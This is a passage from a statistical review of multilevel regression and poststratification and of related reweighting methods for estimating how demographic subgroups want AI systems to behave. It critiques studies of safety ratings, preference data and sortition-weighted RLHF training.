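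Marbach's own method avoids guessing the table. It finds the lowest and highest MRP estimates that any table consistent with the known totals could produce:

lowest = minimum of Σ *πⱼθⱼ*, highest = maximum of Σ *πⱼθⱼ*

*πⱼ* is cell *j*'s unknown share of the group. The shares can't be negative, must sum to one and must match every known total. These conditions are all linear, so standard linear programming software finds both limits exactly. Marbach also allows for sampling error by repeating the calculation for many plausible sets of cell predictions.

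The distance between the limits depends on whether the characteristics interact. In the example above, suppose support is 40% among younger people who are not daily users, daily use adds 10 percentage points, and being over 65 subtracts 5. The group's average is then 40.5% whatever the overlap, because each effect applies to a known share of people. If older daily users are a further 20 points less supportive, the average can be anywhere from 36.5% to 40.5%, depending on the overlap.

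Marbach found the same pattern in four Swiss referendums, where the census doesn't record party identification but each canton's party vote shares are known. The limits were 1.6 points apart on average when party had the same effect (inside the logistic formula) for everyone, and 4.6 points apart when its effect could vary by gender, education and age. In three of the four referendums, every estimate within the first set of limits had a lower mean squared error than the estimate that left party out of the frame.

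Adding age to a frame for US state senate districts didn't improve estimates of opinion on same-sex marriage as much, because age predicted those opinions much less well than party predicted the Swiss votes. So an extra characteristic is worth the trouble of adding only if it predicts the answer well.

The Swiss limits were narrow partly because Marbach knew the party shares within each canton. If we know only the national share of people who use chatbots daily, we can infer very little about a group that makes up 2% of the population, since all or none of its members could be daily users. If support is 60% among the group's daily users and 40% among the rest, the group's average could be anywhere between 40% and 60%. If another survey showed that between 30% and 50% of the group uses chatbots daily, the range would narrow to 46–50%.

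### Ratings, comparisons and repeated answers

Many questions about AI behaviour don't have a yes/no answer. For a rating from 1 to 7, a common choice is an ordered model:

Pr(rating is *c* or lower) = logit⁻¹( *κ*꜀ − *η* )

*η* is the sum of the same adjustments as before, and the cut-points *κ*₁ to *κ*₆ divide the scale into seven categories. The researcher predicts the share of each cell that gives each rating, then averages each rating's share across cells to get the subgroup's full distribution. However, the simplest version of the model only moves a cell's ratings up or down together. If a small group has the usual average but is far more divided, the estimates will not show the division unless the researcher also lets the spread vary between groups.

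Other studies ask people which of two AI responses they prefer. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses a model in which the probability of choosing language model *i* over language model *j* depends on:

*η* = ( *θᵢ* − *θⱼ* ) + ( *uᵢ* − *uⱼ* ) / √3

*θ* is a language model's general appeal, and *u* is the sum of three adjustments to it, for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps their sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. The formula depends only on differences, so comparisons can't show whether a group finds either response acceptable.

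Raters usually judge many responses each, so the model has to account for which answers came from the same person, usually by including a varying intercept for each person. Suppose that 10 members of a group make 60 judgements each, and that the variance of 0.25 is made up of 0.05 between people and 0.20 between one person's judgements. A model that treats the 600 judgements as coming from 600 different people gives the group's answers a weight of 0.96. The correct variance of the group's average is 0.05/10 + 0.20/600, or 0.0053, so the correct weight is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0053), or 0.65. With the earlier figures of 80% and 55%, the wrong model estimates 79% with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the correct one estimates 71% with a standard deviation of 6 points.

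### Estimating several answers together

Standard MRP handles one question at a time, so it can't show what share of a group wants both fewer refusals and more warnings, for example. Goplerud and Auslen (2025), in *Multivariate MRP*, solve this by treating each combination of answers as one response. Two yes/no questions have four combinations. A model for several unordered options, multinomial logistic regression, predicts the share of every cell that gives each combination:

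Pr(combination *l*) = *e*^(*ψₗ*) / Σ *e*^(*ψₖ*), where the sum runs over all combinations *k*

Each *ψ* is built from varying intercepts, as before, but the intercepts now differ by answer as well as by group. After the usual averaging, the researcher can add the estimates for combinations of answers to get the result for one question, or divide them to find, for example, what share of the people who want fewer refusals also want more warnings.

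Goplerud and Auslen tested the method on US party identification and six policy questions, using samples of 2,000. One approach analysed the party and policy answers separately and assumed that they were unrelated among people with the same demographics. Its average error in the share of people giving each combination of answers was about 60% larger than that of an established two-step method. Goplerud and Auslen's joint model did about as well as the two-step method, and nearly 10% better once they added each state's party shares from an earlier survey.

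They needed that addition because past presidential vote predicts how many people are Democrats or Republicans but poorly predicts how many are independents. A predictor therefore has to work for every question in the model. This is hard for AI behaviour, where good predictors are scarce even for one question.

The number of combinations is another limit. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and most would have no respondents in a typical AI survey. The model also uses only people who answered every question in the combination. YouGov gave each person a random 10 of its 15 questions about AI, so only about 460 people (43% of the sample) were asked any given pair of questions, and about 285 were asked any given three. Goplerud and Auslen use a fast approximation that estimated their model in about three minutes, but it measures uncertainty poorly. They suggest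 refitting the model to resampled data if a researcher needs uncertainty intervals, as anyone studying a small group would.

### What the method assumes, and how it can erase disagreement

MRP assumes that the frame is accurate and that respondents in each cell resemble the non-respondents in that cell. It also assumes that all groups' departures from their predictions come from a single distribution. If the regression is wrong, MRP is not guaranteed to correct the error. Some other estimators, called doubly robust, also model who takes part in the survey and remain approximately unbiased if either model is right. Kawano and colleagues note that nobody has shown MRP to be doubly robust, although one recent version uses estimated chances of taking part as a predictor in the regression.

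The assumption about departures can hide real disagreement. If true support is 80% in the group of 10 for which the model predicts 55%, the pooled estimate averages 62% across many samples, so the method removes 18 of the 25 points by which the group differs. The reported interval also usually misses the true value. If 8 of the 10 say yes, it runs from about 46% to 79%. It includes 80% only if at least 9 say yes, which happens about 38% of the time. Coverage averaged over all groups could still be 95% if the model's assumptions hold, because few groups are this unusual.

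Estimates for a dissenting group are even less accurate when the other groups agree with each other. If 19 of 20 groups have 55% support and one has 80%, the average is 56% and the standard deviation between groups is only 5.4 points. A model with no other predictors that estimated both figures perfectly would give 10 respondents from the dissenting group a weight of 0.11. If 8 of them said yes, the group's estimate would be 59%. The weight is low because the other 19 groups agree, which leads the model to attribute most of the twentieth group's difference from the average to noise.

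Pooling also makes groups look more alike. With a weight of 0.29, groups whose true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points around their predictions will have pooled estimates with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. If the estimates suggest that everyone wants much the same from AI, the similarity may be an effect of small samples.

More respondents weaken the pull, so in principle they solve these problems. But they don't help the model capture a difference it has no term for. The simple model above adds separate adjustments for age, education and region. If young graduates in one region want something that other young people, other graduates and the region's other residents don't, the model can't represent that preference, even with 1,000 of those graduates in the sample. The researcher can fix this by adding a varying intercept for the combination of age, education and region,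 which the model then pools like any other varying intercept.

Some disagreement is hidden because the survey and the frame don't record the relevant trait. If they omit religion, for example, a religious minority's views are averaged into cells defined by age, sex and education, and no choice of model can recover them.

When a particular group matters, a researcher can publish its direct estimate and number of respondents beside the pooled figure to show how much the model changed the estimate. Recruiting more members of the group helps more, because it reduces the bias. In the example where the group's true figure is 80% and the predicted figure is 55%, going from 10 respondents to 100 would cut the average bias from 18 points to 5.

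## Tests of the method against surveys large enough to check it

Researchers can test how accurate MRP is by starting with a survey large enough to estimate subgroup averages well without it. They treat the full survey's average answer in each subgroup as the truth, draw a random sample of perhaps 1,500 respondents, apply MRP to that sample alone and compare the estimates with the truth. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how accurate the method usually is for that question and how much its accuracy varies with the people drawn.

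Such a test can't detect bias in the large survey. If its panel is five points more permissive than the public, an estimate that reproduces the panel's view will get a perfect score. Elections allow a stricter test because the official result includes voters who never answer polls. None of the tests below are about AI behaviour, and most are about American politics.

### From a handful of questions to 89

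Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, used more than 100 surveys on gay rights and data from the 1988 presidential election to compare MRP with direct estimates for US states. Both methods worked well with very large samples. Reducing the samples to the size of an ordinary national poll made the direct estimates much worse but hardly affected MRP. They concluded that about 1,400 respondents can be enough for respectable estimates of state opinion.

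Earlier work had tested small samples on only two questions, same-sex marriage and presidential vote. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, found 89 policy questions that at least 25,000 people had answered in large national surveys. For each question, they drew 200 samples of 1,500 respondents. Their model used age, education, gender and race, plus the Republican share of each state's presidential vote and the percentage of its residents who are Evangelical or Mormon.

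They scored the estimates by their correlation with true state opinion. The average correlation was 0.91 for the best question and 0.09 for the worst, with a median of 0.56. The average was below 0.5 for 33 of the 89 questions.

Two things explained most of this variation: how well vote and religion predicted a state's opinion, and how much states differed in the first place. Both were more favourable for the 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, which include the kind that earlier tests had used:

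| | 13 cultural questions | 76 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with true state opinion | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Average error, divided by the standard deviation of opinion between states | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Share of the differences between states that vote and religion explain | 63% | 31% |
| Share of all variation in opinion that lies between states | 2.4% | 0.9% |

The pooling formula helps explain these results. In a sample of 1,500, about half of the states have fewer than 20 respondents. If opinion is evenly split, the figures in the table imply that 20 respondents get a weight of only 0.15 on the cultural questions and 0.11 on the others, so the estimate is mostly prediction. If it were all prediction, and the model had learned the effects of vote and religion perfectly, the correlation would be the square root of the share of variance they explain. This is 0.79 for the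 cultural questions and 0.56 for the others, close to what Buttice and Highton observed. For very small groups, then, MRP seems to be about as good as its group-level predictors.

The method was still usually better than the direct estimates. With 20 respondents in every state, direct estimates for the other 76 questions would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the truth.

The strength of the demographic predictors barely mattered, but this may not apply to groups defined by age or sex. States have fairly similar mixes of men and women, young and old, so these traits can't explain much of the difference between states. But when the groups are age bands, the researcher is trying to estimate the age adjustments themselves.

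Lax and Phillips replied in *Mister P* (2013), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, that they had long urged care with MRP and had stressed in 2009 that it needs a good model. Buttice and Highton (2013) answered that a researcher with one national sample and no knowledge of the true values will find it difficult to tell whether the estimates are any good. For a single question, the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.12 across samples, so a question that averages 0.56 could easily give 0.44 or 0.68. They also pointed out, in a response reproduced in PolMeth's *Being Careful with Multilevel Regression with Poststratification*, that only two other published studies had tested MRP on samples of this size, covering seven different questions between them.

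Buttice and Highton's results probably understate MRP's accuracy somewhat, because the state averages they treat as the truth contain sampling error too. A typical question had about 33,000 respondents, which leaves a mid-sized state with about 440 and a standard error of 2.4 points. On the 76 other questions, the standard deviation across states is only about 5 points. Vote and religion can't predict the random part of a state's average, so the comparison counts some of that sampling error as MRP's error. Buttice and Highton defend the design by noting that the results were nearly identical when they added each state's average ideology, measured on the same respondents, to the model.

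### Ranking groups and getting their levels right

Correlation measures only whether estimates rise and fall with the truth. Suppose true support in three groups is 40%, 50% and 60%. Estimates of 49%, 50% and 51% correlate perfectly with the truth, even though they show a gap of 2 points between the highest and lowest groups instead of 20. So do estimates of 60%, 70% and 80%, which are all 20 points too high. When groups are very similar, estimates can be close to the truth but correlate poorly with it. If true support is 49%, 50% and 51%, estimates of 51%, 50% and 49% have an average error of only 1.3 points but put the groups in reverse order.

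Buttice and Highton emphasised correlation because political scientists mostly use state estimates to study whether more supportive states adopt different policies. An AI company deciding whether most members of a group would accept legal advice from a chatbot needs to know the level of support in that group. If the company only wants to know which groups to interview first about changing a default, a ranking of the groups by support is enough.

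Dimiter Toshkov tested MRP on Eurobarometer surveys in 2015. According to PoliSciData's summary, MRP recovered countries' average attitudes reliably, but researchers should be cautious about using it for precise rankings or for the most extreme countries.

The average error can be low even when a few errors are large. If 19 groups are each off by 2 points and the twentieth is off by 20, the average error is 2.9 points. Buttice and Highton's results include such large errors. For each state, they averaged the estimates over all 200 samples, subtracted the true value and divided by the standard deviation of opinion between states. The average size of this bias was 0.53, but 14% of the biases were larger than 1, or about seven states per question. Averaging over 200 samples removes nearly all sampling error, so these large biases came from the model.

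### Samples that leave out the wrong people

Buttice and Highton drew their samples at random from the survey that served as the truth, so selection bias could not affect their results. Surveys about AI mostly rely on volunteers, which can introduce this bias.

The best-known test on volunteers is by Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, who polled Xbox players about the 2012 US presidential election. Xbox players are much younger and more male than the electorate. The researchers corrected for this with MRP, using how people had voted in the previous election as well as demographics. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, report that the resulting state estimates were good. Cerina and Duch suspect the enormous sample contributed to the success, and a survey of 1,500 people can't match its size.

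Past vote probably contributed a lot too. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* reports that the accuracy of the adjusted polls depended much more on the choice of variables than on the statistical method. Adding political variables gave better results than using demographics alone.

Kawano and colleagues tested what happens when a model omits the variable that determines who is likely to enter the sample. They took 1.48 million official records for California, divided into 281 areas, and estimated the share of people in each area with means-tested public health coverage. Coverage is a fact rather than an opinion, but the researchers knew the true share in every area. They repeatedly drew a random sample of about 7,300 people, or 26 per area, and a biased sample of about 74,000. A person's chance of entering the biased sample depended on income, which none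 of the models included.

They set the overall bias at 3, 6 or 19 points to imitate a good opt-in panel, a typical one and the worst that Pew researchers had documented. This table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for an area, with coverage in brackets:

| Method | 3-point bias | 6-point bias | 19-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates, random sample | 13.5 points (91%) | 13.5 (91%) | 13.5 (91%) |
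| Partially pooled model, random sample | 5.7 (95%) | 5.7 (95%) | 5.7 (95%) |
| MRP, biased sample | 3.5 (77%) | 5.5 (32%) | 17.5 (0%) |
| Both samples, weighted using the answer itself | 2.2 (95%) | 2.4 (94%) | 4.0 (77%) |

The first two rows show that with 26 random respondents per group, pooling more than halved the error, and the intervals still contained the truth about as often as they should. The third row shows that, with a typical opt-in bias, MRP on 74,000 volunteers was barely more accurate than pooling 7,300 random respondents. Its intervals contained the truth only a third of the time because they were narrow and centred on the wrong value.

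A small survey with the same bias would have better coverage because its intervals are wider. If a group's pooled estimate has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, as in the earlier example with 10 respondents, an extra bias of 6 points reduces coverage from 95% to about 89%.

For the last row, Kawano and colleagues used a random sample that had answered the same question. They modelled whether each person was in the biased sample or the random one, using the answer itself as a predictor. If people with health coverage are too common among the volunteers, even after allowing for age, race and sex, this method gives them less weight. A researcher studying AI could do the same by paying to put a few key questions to a randomly recruited panel.

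### Correcting with a known total

Cerina and Duch's method needs no second sample to correct for selection that depends on the answer. It adapts a correction that King and Zeng devised for logistic regression. In the earlier example, people who would allow AI legal advice were one and a half times as likely as others to join a panel, which raised their share from 40% to 50%. In a logistic regression, this selection adds log 1.5, or 0.405, to everyone's predicted log-odds of support. Subtracting 0.405 takes a prediction of 50% back to 40%, and one of 70% back to 61%. But the researcher has to know roughly how common the view is in the population, or how much selection favours it, and can't learn either from the sample alone.

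Cerina and Duch applied the method to Twitter users before the 2020 US election. Crowdworkers and language models inferred users' demographics and voting intentions from their posts. The language models were classifying real people, not answering in their place. The corrected state estimates were about as accurate as those from polling aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight and from MRP fitted to an expensive, high-quality academic survey. In simulations, the correction also beat ordinary MRP when selection depended on the answer. Auxiliary data helped a lot in the election test, though, because the poststratification frame included how people had voted in 2016 and the model used each state's results from 2012 and 2016.

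Researchers can also use election results to correct MRP estimates. In *Deep Interactions with MRP*, Ghitza and Gelman (2013) studied voting among groups defined by combinations of characteristics, such as ethnicity, income and state. Their model includes the partially pooled adjustments for such combinations described earlier. They then shifted all the predictions in a state by the same amount inside the logistic formula until the total matched the official result.

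This guarantees the right total for the state but not for any group within it. The estimate could be too high for one income group and too low for another, with the errors cancelling out. Nobody can check the group estimates, because ballots are secret and officials don't publish votes by income. Ghitza and Gelman's work shows how to model interactions in small groups, but it is therefore much weaker evidence that the resulting estimates are accurate.

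Marble and Clinton, in *Improving Small-Area Estimates of Public Opinion by Calibrating to Known Population Quantities*, extend the adjustment to questions that have no official answer. If a poll overstates the Democratic vote in a county, it probably also overstates support for policies that Democrats like. They estimate how strongly the county differences in the two answers go together and move the second estimate accordingly:

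predicted shift for the policy = *ρ* × ( *σ*ₚ / *σ*ᵥ ) × shift for the vote

*ρ* is the correlation between the county adjustments for policy and vote, after accounting for the model's other predictors, and *σ*ₚ and *σ*ᵥ are the standard deviations of those adjustments. Suppose the model puts the Democratic vote in a county at 50% and the official result is 45%, a shift of −0.20 on the log-odds scale. If the standard deviations are equal, an estimate of 55% support for the policy falls to 51% when *ρ* is 0.8, but only to 54.5% when *ρ* is 0.1.

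Marble and Clinton tested this on polls taken before Michigan's 2022 elections. Calibrating to the result for governor reduced the county-level error by about two-thirds in the race for secretary of state and in a referendum on reproductive rights. The method should do best in contests like these, which probably divided voters along much the same lines as the governor's race. The method can also overcorrect if *ρ* is too large. This could happen because people who answer polls tend to be more educated and interested in politics, so their opinions may be more strongly correlated with one another than other people's are.

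### Whether questions about AI behaviour meet the conditions

MRP did well in these tests when the differences between groups were large enough to detect, when data from outside the survey predicted those differences, and when the model included the variables that affected who ended up in the sample. Nobody appears to have directly checked whether these conditions hold for preferences about AI behaviour, so what follows is inferred from the surveys described earlier.

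Some questions probably divide groups enough for MRP to rank the groups. In YouGov's poll on legal advice, the 11-point gap between men and women accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in answers. This share falls between the two that Buttice and Highton found for differences between states, one for cultural questions and one for the others. But on questions like those in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, where demographic groups barely differed, MRP will get the groups' levels roughly right and their ranking mostly wrong.

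Good group-level predictors are harder to find for preferences about AI behaviour. Past vote might help for regions, though probably less than it does on abortion. Demographic groups such as women over 65 have no official vote share, and a model with six age bands has only six data points for estimating how a band's characteristics relate to its opinion.

The condition on selection is the one that surveys about AI are least likely to meet. Censuses don't record familiarity with AI, which plausibly affects both who joins an online panel and what they want from a chatbot. Income similarly affected both selection and health coverage in Kawano and colleagues' test.

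Estimates of preferences about AI behaviour mostly can't be calibrated to a known total, because there is no official count, such as a referendum result, of how people want chatbots to answer. A survey could include a question whose population result is known, such as past vote, but Marble and Clinton's method would then adjust the AI estimates only to the extent that answers to that question correlate with AI preferences.

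The existing surveys are also too small for a test like Buttice and Highton's. The largest one described earlier, by Zhang and colleagues, has about 3,000 people per country, and each of them judged a third of the requests. The "truth" for men or women in one country would therefore rest on about 500 answers per request, with a margin of error of 4 points. That is precise enough to check MRP on samples of a few hundred people. But if each country were divided into 12 groups by age and sex, each group would have about 83 answers per request and a margin of 11 points, as large as many of the differences MRP would have to recover.

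## Multilevel models and reweighting applied to ratings of AI responses

Surveys mostly ask people what they want from AI in general, whereas raters judge actual replies, and one rater may judge hundreds. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted multilevel models to such ratings to find out how judgements of a chatbot's safety vary with race, gender, age and education.

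The 252 raters, in the US and India, judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Between 60 and 104 raters judged each conversation, giving 101,286 conversation-rater pairs. Raters answered 16 to 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply. A rater's overall rating was unsafe if any answer was "unsafe", unsure if any was "unsure" and none was "unsafe", and safe otherwise.

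In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. About 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, against 36% of the 25 White raters. The margin of error on this 34-point gap is 27 points, so even with 104 raters in total, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points.

### The ordinal model

The model resembles the one for ratings from 1 to 7 described earlier:

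Pr(rating is *c* or lower) = Φ( *κ*꜀ − *η* )

*η* = demographic terms + *u*[rater] + *v*[conversation]

*u*[each rater] ~ Normal(0, *σ*ᵤ²), *v*[each conversation] ~ Normal(0, *σ*ᵥ²)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much as logit⁻¹ does. The cut-point *κ*₁ separates safe from unsure, and *κ*₂ separates unsure from unsafe, so a higher *η* means a less favourable rating. The rater effect *u* allows for some people being stricter than others, and the conversation effect *v* for some conversations being worse.

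The demographic terms cover race, gender, age and education. The fullest model fitted to all the data also includes the phase of data collection, and lets race interact with each of the other terms. Phases 1 and 2 used the same 990 conversations. Phase 3 used 350 other conversations, more of them harmful, and 104 American raters balanced by race, gender and age.

The coefficients imply the following chances that a college-educated rater in phase 1 gives a typical conversation a rating other than "safe":

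| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 14% | 20% |
| East Asian | 11% | 4% |
| South Asian | 20% | 44% |

Homan and colleagues report each coefficient as a multiplier, where 1 means no effect. Being an East Asian woman has a multiplier of 0.465 (95% interval 0.232 to 0.928), on top of the separate effects of being East Asian and being a woman. For South Asian women the multiplier is 1.564, but its interval (0.873 to 2.826) includes 1, so the wider gender gap among South Asian raters could be due to chance.

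The result for East Asian women is less certain than its interval suggests. The model has 35 interactions between race and gender, age or education, and this is the only one whose interval excludes 1. If none of these interactions were real, one or two intervals would probably exclude 1 by chance. The data also include only 24 East Asian raters, counting both women and men.

Older raters were less likely to call a conversation unsafe. The multiplier for age is 0.651 (0.547 to 0.770), and values below 1 mean fewer unsafe ratings. This agrees with a passage in the text that links youth to more "unsafe" ratings, but contradicts another that links greater age to fewer "safe" ones.

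Adding the interactions barely improved the model's fit. The expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts ratings left out of the fitting, rose by 25, from −47,374 to −47,349, over tens of thousands of ratings. The share of variance explained by the whole model stayed at 60.4%. Homan and colleagues accept that predictive power was roughly the same but value the interactions for the detail they add.

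Missing data probably explains why demographics seem to help much more when compared with a model that has only rater and conversation effects, which scored −56,412. The measure is a sum over ratings, and 44 raters did not report their race. Dropping about a sixth of the ratings would by itself account for a difference of that size.

Neither comparison tests how well demographics predict a new person's answers, which matters most for subgroups. Leave-one-out tests normally omit one rating at a time, so the model can already estimate how strict the rater is from their hundreds of other ratings. Leaving out all of a rater's ratings at once would be a better test.

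### Demographic groups without partial pooling

This multilevel model partially pools only raters and conversations. The demographic terms are ordinary regression coefficients with weak priors. In a Bayesian model, a prior specifies which values are plausible before the data are considered. Homan and colleagues describe theirs as a Student *t* distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 2.5. The prior's width is fixed in advance, whereas partial pooling estimates from the data how much groups differ.

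This leaves estimates for small groups very unstable. The "Other" race category has seven raters: four Middle Eastern or North African, two who preferred not to state their race, and one who chose "Other". Homan and colleagues estimate that this group is 2.6 times as likely as White raters not to answer "safe", with an interval from 0.89 to 8.28, and call the difference robust. In terms of the table above, the chance is 44% for men in this group, with an interval from 11% to 85%, and 14% for White men.

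Two of the main findings depend on the ten Indigenous raters. In the first, their estimated chance of rating a conversation unsafe rises from 20% when experts judged it benign to 53% when experts judged it extreme, while the chance for White raters rises by 11 percentage points. The interval for this interaction just excludes no effect (1.03 to 1.53). The second, a multiplier of 3.12 for Indigenous raters who did not go beyond high school, is based on only some of those ten people, and its interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71.

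A model with pooled group effects would replace the demographic coefficients with varying intercepts:

*η* = *a*[race] + *b*[gender] + *c*[age] + *d*[race and gender] + *u*[rater] + *v*[conversation]

*a*[each race] ~ Normal(0, *σ*ₐ²), *d*[each combination] ~ Normal(0, *σ*ᵈ²)

and likewise for the other terms.

A rough calculation shows how pooling would affect the estimates for the group of seven. The coefficient for "Other" is 0.955, and its interval implies a standard error of about 0.57. Suppose groups' true coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about the spread of the race estimates in the model without interactions. The pooling weight on the group's own estimate is then 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.57²), or 0.43. If the average group answers like White raters, the coefficient falls to 0.42 and the chance for men falls from 44% to 25%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that chance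 would fall to 16%.

The prior that Homan and colleagues describe would leave a weight of about 0.95, but the actual prior may have been narrower. When the model has no data on a combination, such as multiracial raters in phase 2, its estimate reproduces the prior, and the intervals for these estimates suggest a scale of about 1. That scale would leave a weight of about 0.75, which is still much weaker pooling. The pooled model also has a weakness, because eight racial groups give only a rough estimate of *σ*ₐ.

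Neither version can represent what happened in the lynching conversation. Both add the same amount to *η* for Black raters in every conversation, apart from any adjustment for its severity. To estimate a group's reaction to a particular conversation, the model needs another pooled term:

*w*[race and conversation] ~ Normal(0, *σ*𝓌²)

Homan and colleagues describe a term of this kind but do not include it in the models they report.

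They also report only coefficients and do not poststratify. None of the studies described so far applies full MRP to a preference about a particular AI behaviour. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* pools its adjustments for groups of raters, but it measures the general appeal of whole language models.

### Many ratings from few people

Each of the 104 raters in phase 3 judged all 350 conversations, so ten of them supply 3,500 ratings. As with the comparisons in Community Alignment, these are worth far fewer independent ones. If *n* raters each give *m* ratings, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

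equivalent number of independent ratings = *n* × *m* / ( 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* )

This is the earlier formula for the variance of a group's average in another form, with *ρ* as the share of the variance that lies between people. With ten raters, 350 ratings each and an illustrative *ρ* of 0.3, the result is 3,500 / 105.7, or about 33. If opinion is evenly split, the margin of error is 17 points, whereas treating the ratings as independent would give less than 2 points.

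More ratings from the same people hardly help:

| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 350 | 31 |
| 10 | 350 | 3,500 | 33 |
| 10 | 3,500 | 35,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 35 | 3,500 | 313 |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for safety ratings. The rater and conversation effects in Homan and colleagues' simplest model imply about 0.28 on the model's underlying scale, assuming their table gives these effects in the same exponentiated form as the coefficients. Homan and colleagues recommend that researchers with a limited budget recruit more people and ask each for fewer ratings.

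### Copying the ratings of underrepresented groups

Reweighting changes how much each rater counts without changing the ratings themselves. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend recruiting raters who reflect the target population, recording their demographics and using poststratification weights to correct any remaining imbalance. Once several raters' answers are merged into one label, they can't be reweighted. Xu and colleagues point out that major public preference datasets either merge answers this way or have a single rater per example.

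*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying the labels of underrepresented raters before training a model on them. Each rater first gets the usual survey weight, which is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. The researcher then multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each rater's labels that many times. If a population is half type A and half type B, but the raters are six As and three Bs, the weights are 0.75 for the As and 1.5 for the Bs. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the researcher includes each A's labels once and each B's labels twice.

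Their test used 3,000 tweets, not AI responses. They started with the share of 12 real annotators who had called each tweet offensive. They then simulated type A raters, whose probability of calling a tweet offensive was 5 to 30 percentage points below that share, and type B raters, whose probability was above it by the same amount. They trained a text classifier on balanced, unbalanced and corrected sets of labels, and compared its predicted probabilities with the original shares.

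With unbalanced labels, the average error grew as the difference between the two types increased, but with the corrected labels it stayed about as low as with balanced ones. The classifier's yes/no decisions were about equally accurate in every case, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. For hate speech, which was much rarer than offensive language, copying did not improve the predicted probabilities across all tweets, though it seemed to help on tweets the annotators disagreed about.

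The simulation makes the method look better than real data would, because Eckman and colleagues drew every label independently, so no simulated rater was consistently strict or lenient. If the three type B raters were real people, copying their labels would also double the influence of their personal quirks. Copying increases the training set from nine labels to twelve but adds no information. By Kish's rule, nine labels weighted this way provide about as much information as eight equally weighted ones.

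### Choosing raters by lottery

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery that must satisfy demographic quotas. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply sortition to the raters in PRISM. Their algorithm finds a lottery over all panels of a fixed size that meet the quotas. It maximises the smallest chance any rater has of being selected, then the next smallest, and so on, to keep people from scarce groups from having almost no chance.

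The "hard" version draws one panel and trains a language model only on its members' choices. The "soft" version keeps everyone but weights each rater by *πᵢ*, their chance of selection:

hard loss = (1/*k*) × Σ *Lᵢ*, over the *k* raters in the panel

soft loss = (1/*k*) × Σ *πᵢLᵢ*, over all raters

The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and *Lᵢ* is its average over rater *i*'s comparisons. Each panel member therefore counts equally, however many comparisons they made. The soft loss equals the hard loss averaged over every panel the lottery could draw.

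Sana and colleagues set quotas for American adults on seven characteristics, including religion and marital status. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 of the 1,394 available raters. Only 56 of the 145 were based in the US, because the quotas did not cover location.

They then trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. For the evaluation they took 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. Another language model, GPT-5.2, wrote 3,000 questions about these principles and ranked the five models' answers to each. The table leaves out the fifth model, which had no preference training and came last:

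| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Average number of the other four models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |

In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time (60.2% to 63.4%), and the soft panel's model did so 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%).

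Sana and colleagues attribute these gains to demographic representation, but that does not explain why the hard panel did so much better than the soft one, since both were meant to match the same mix of people. Repetition may explain the difference. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data made more passes over it, and the models that made more passes ranked higher. Shorter training on the two smaller datasets narrowed the gaps slightly and left the order unchanged, but the hard panel's model still made about 12 passes. Training a model on data from 145 raters chosen without quotas would show how much the quotas contributed.

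The soft panel gives each rater's comparisons a fixed total weight, while the unweighted model gives more influence to people who made more comparisons. The soft panel's small advantage could come from this difference instead of from the demographic weights. The confidence intervals also cover only variation in the rankings. Sana and colleagues drew one panel, and another might have done better or worse.

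The evaluation measures how well a model follows principles from the American public as a whole, so it doesn't show whether any subgroup was better served. A group that makes up 2% of the population would get about three seats on a panel of 145. The quotas also apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right number of older people and the right number of Muslims without including a single older Muslim.

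Like ordinary weighting, neither copying labels nor sortition can help a group with no raters. There are no labels to copy, and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. Sortition cannot fill a quota from a group that is missing from the pool, and removing the quota leaves the group out.

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, tried a different way of giving groups equal influence. They studied content moderation, using labels for whether it would be unfair to delete one of two similar comments but not the other. They trained separate classifiers on the labels of men, women, Democrats and so on, then combined the classifiers' predictions by vote. The vote predicted the answers of 9 of 24 combined groups significantly better than a single classifier trained on all the labels, and predicted none significantly worse.

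The gain may come from voting itself rather than from fairer representation, because a vote among several classifiers is often more accurate than a single classifier. Voting also helped White annotators and those over 38, groups for which the classifiers already tended to do well. For the smallest combined group, which had five annotators, balanced accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

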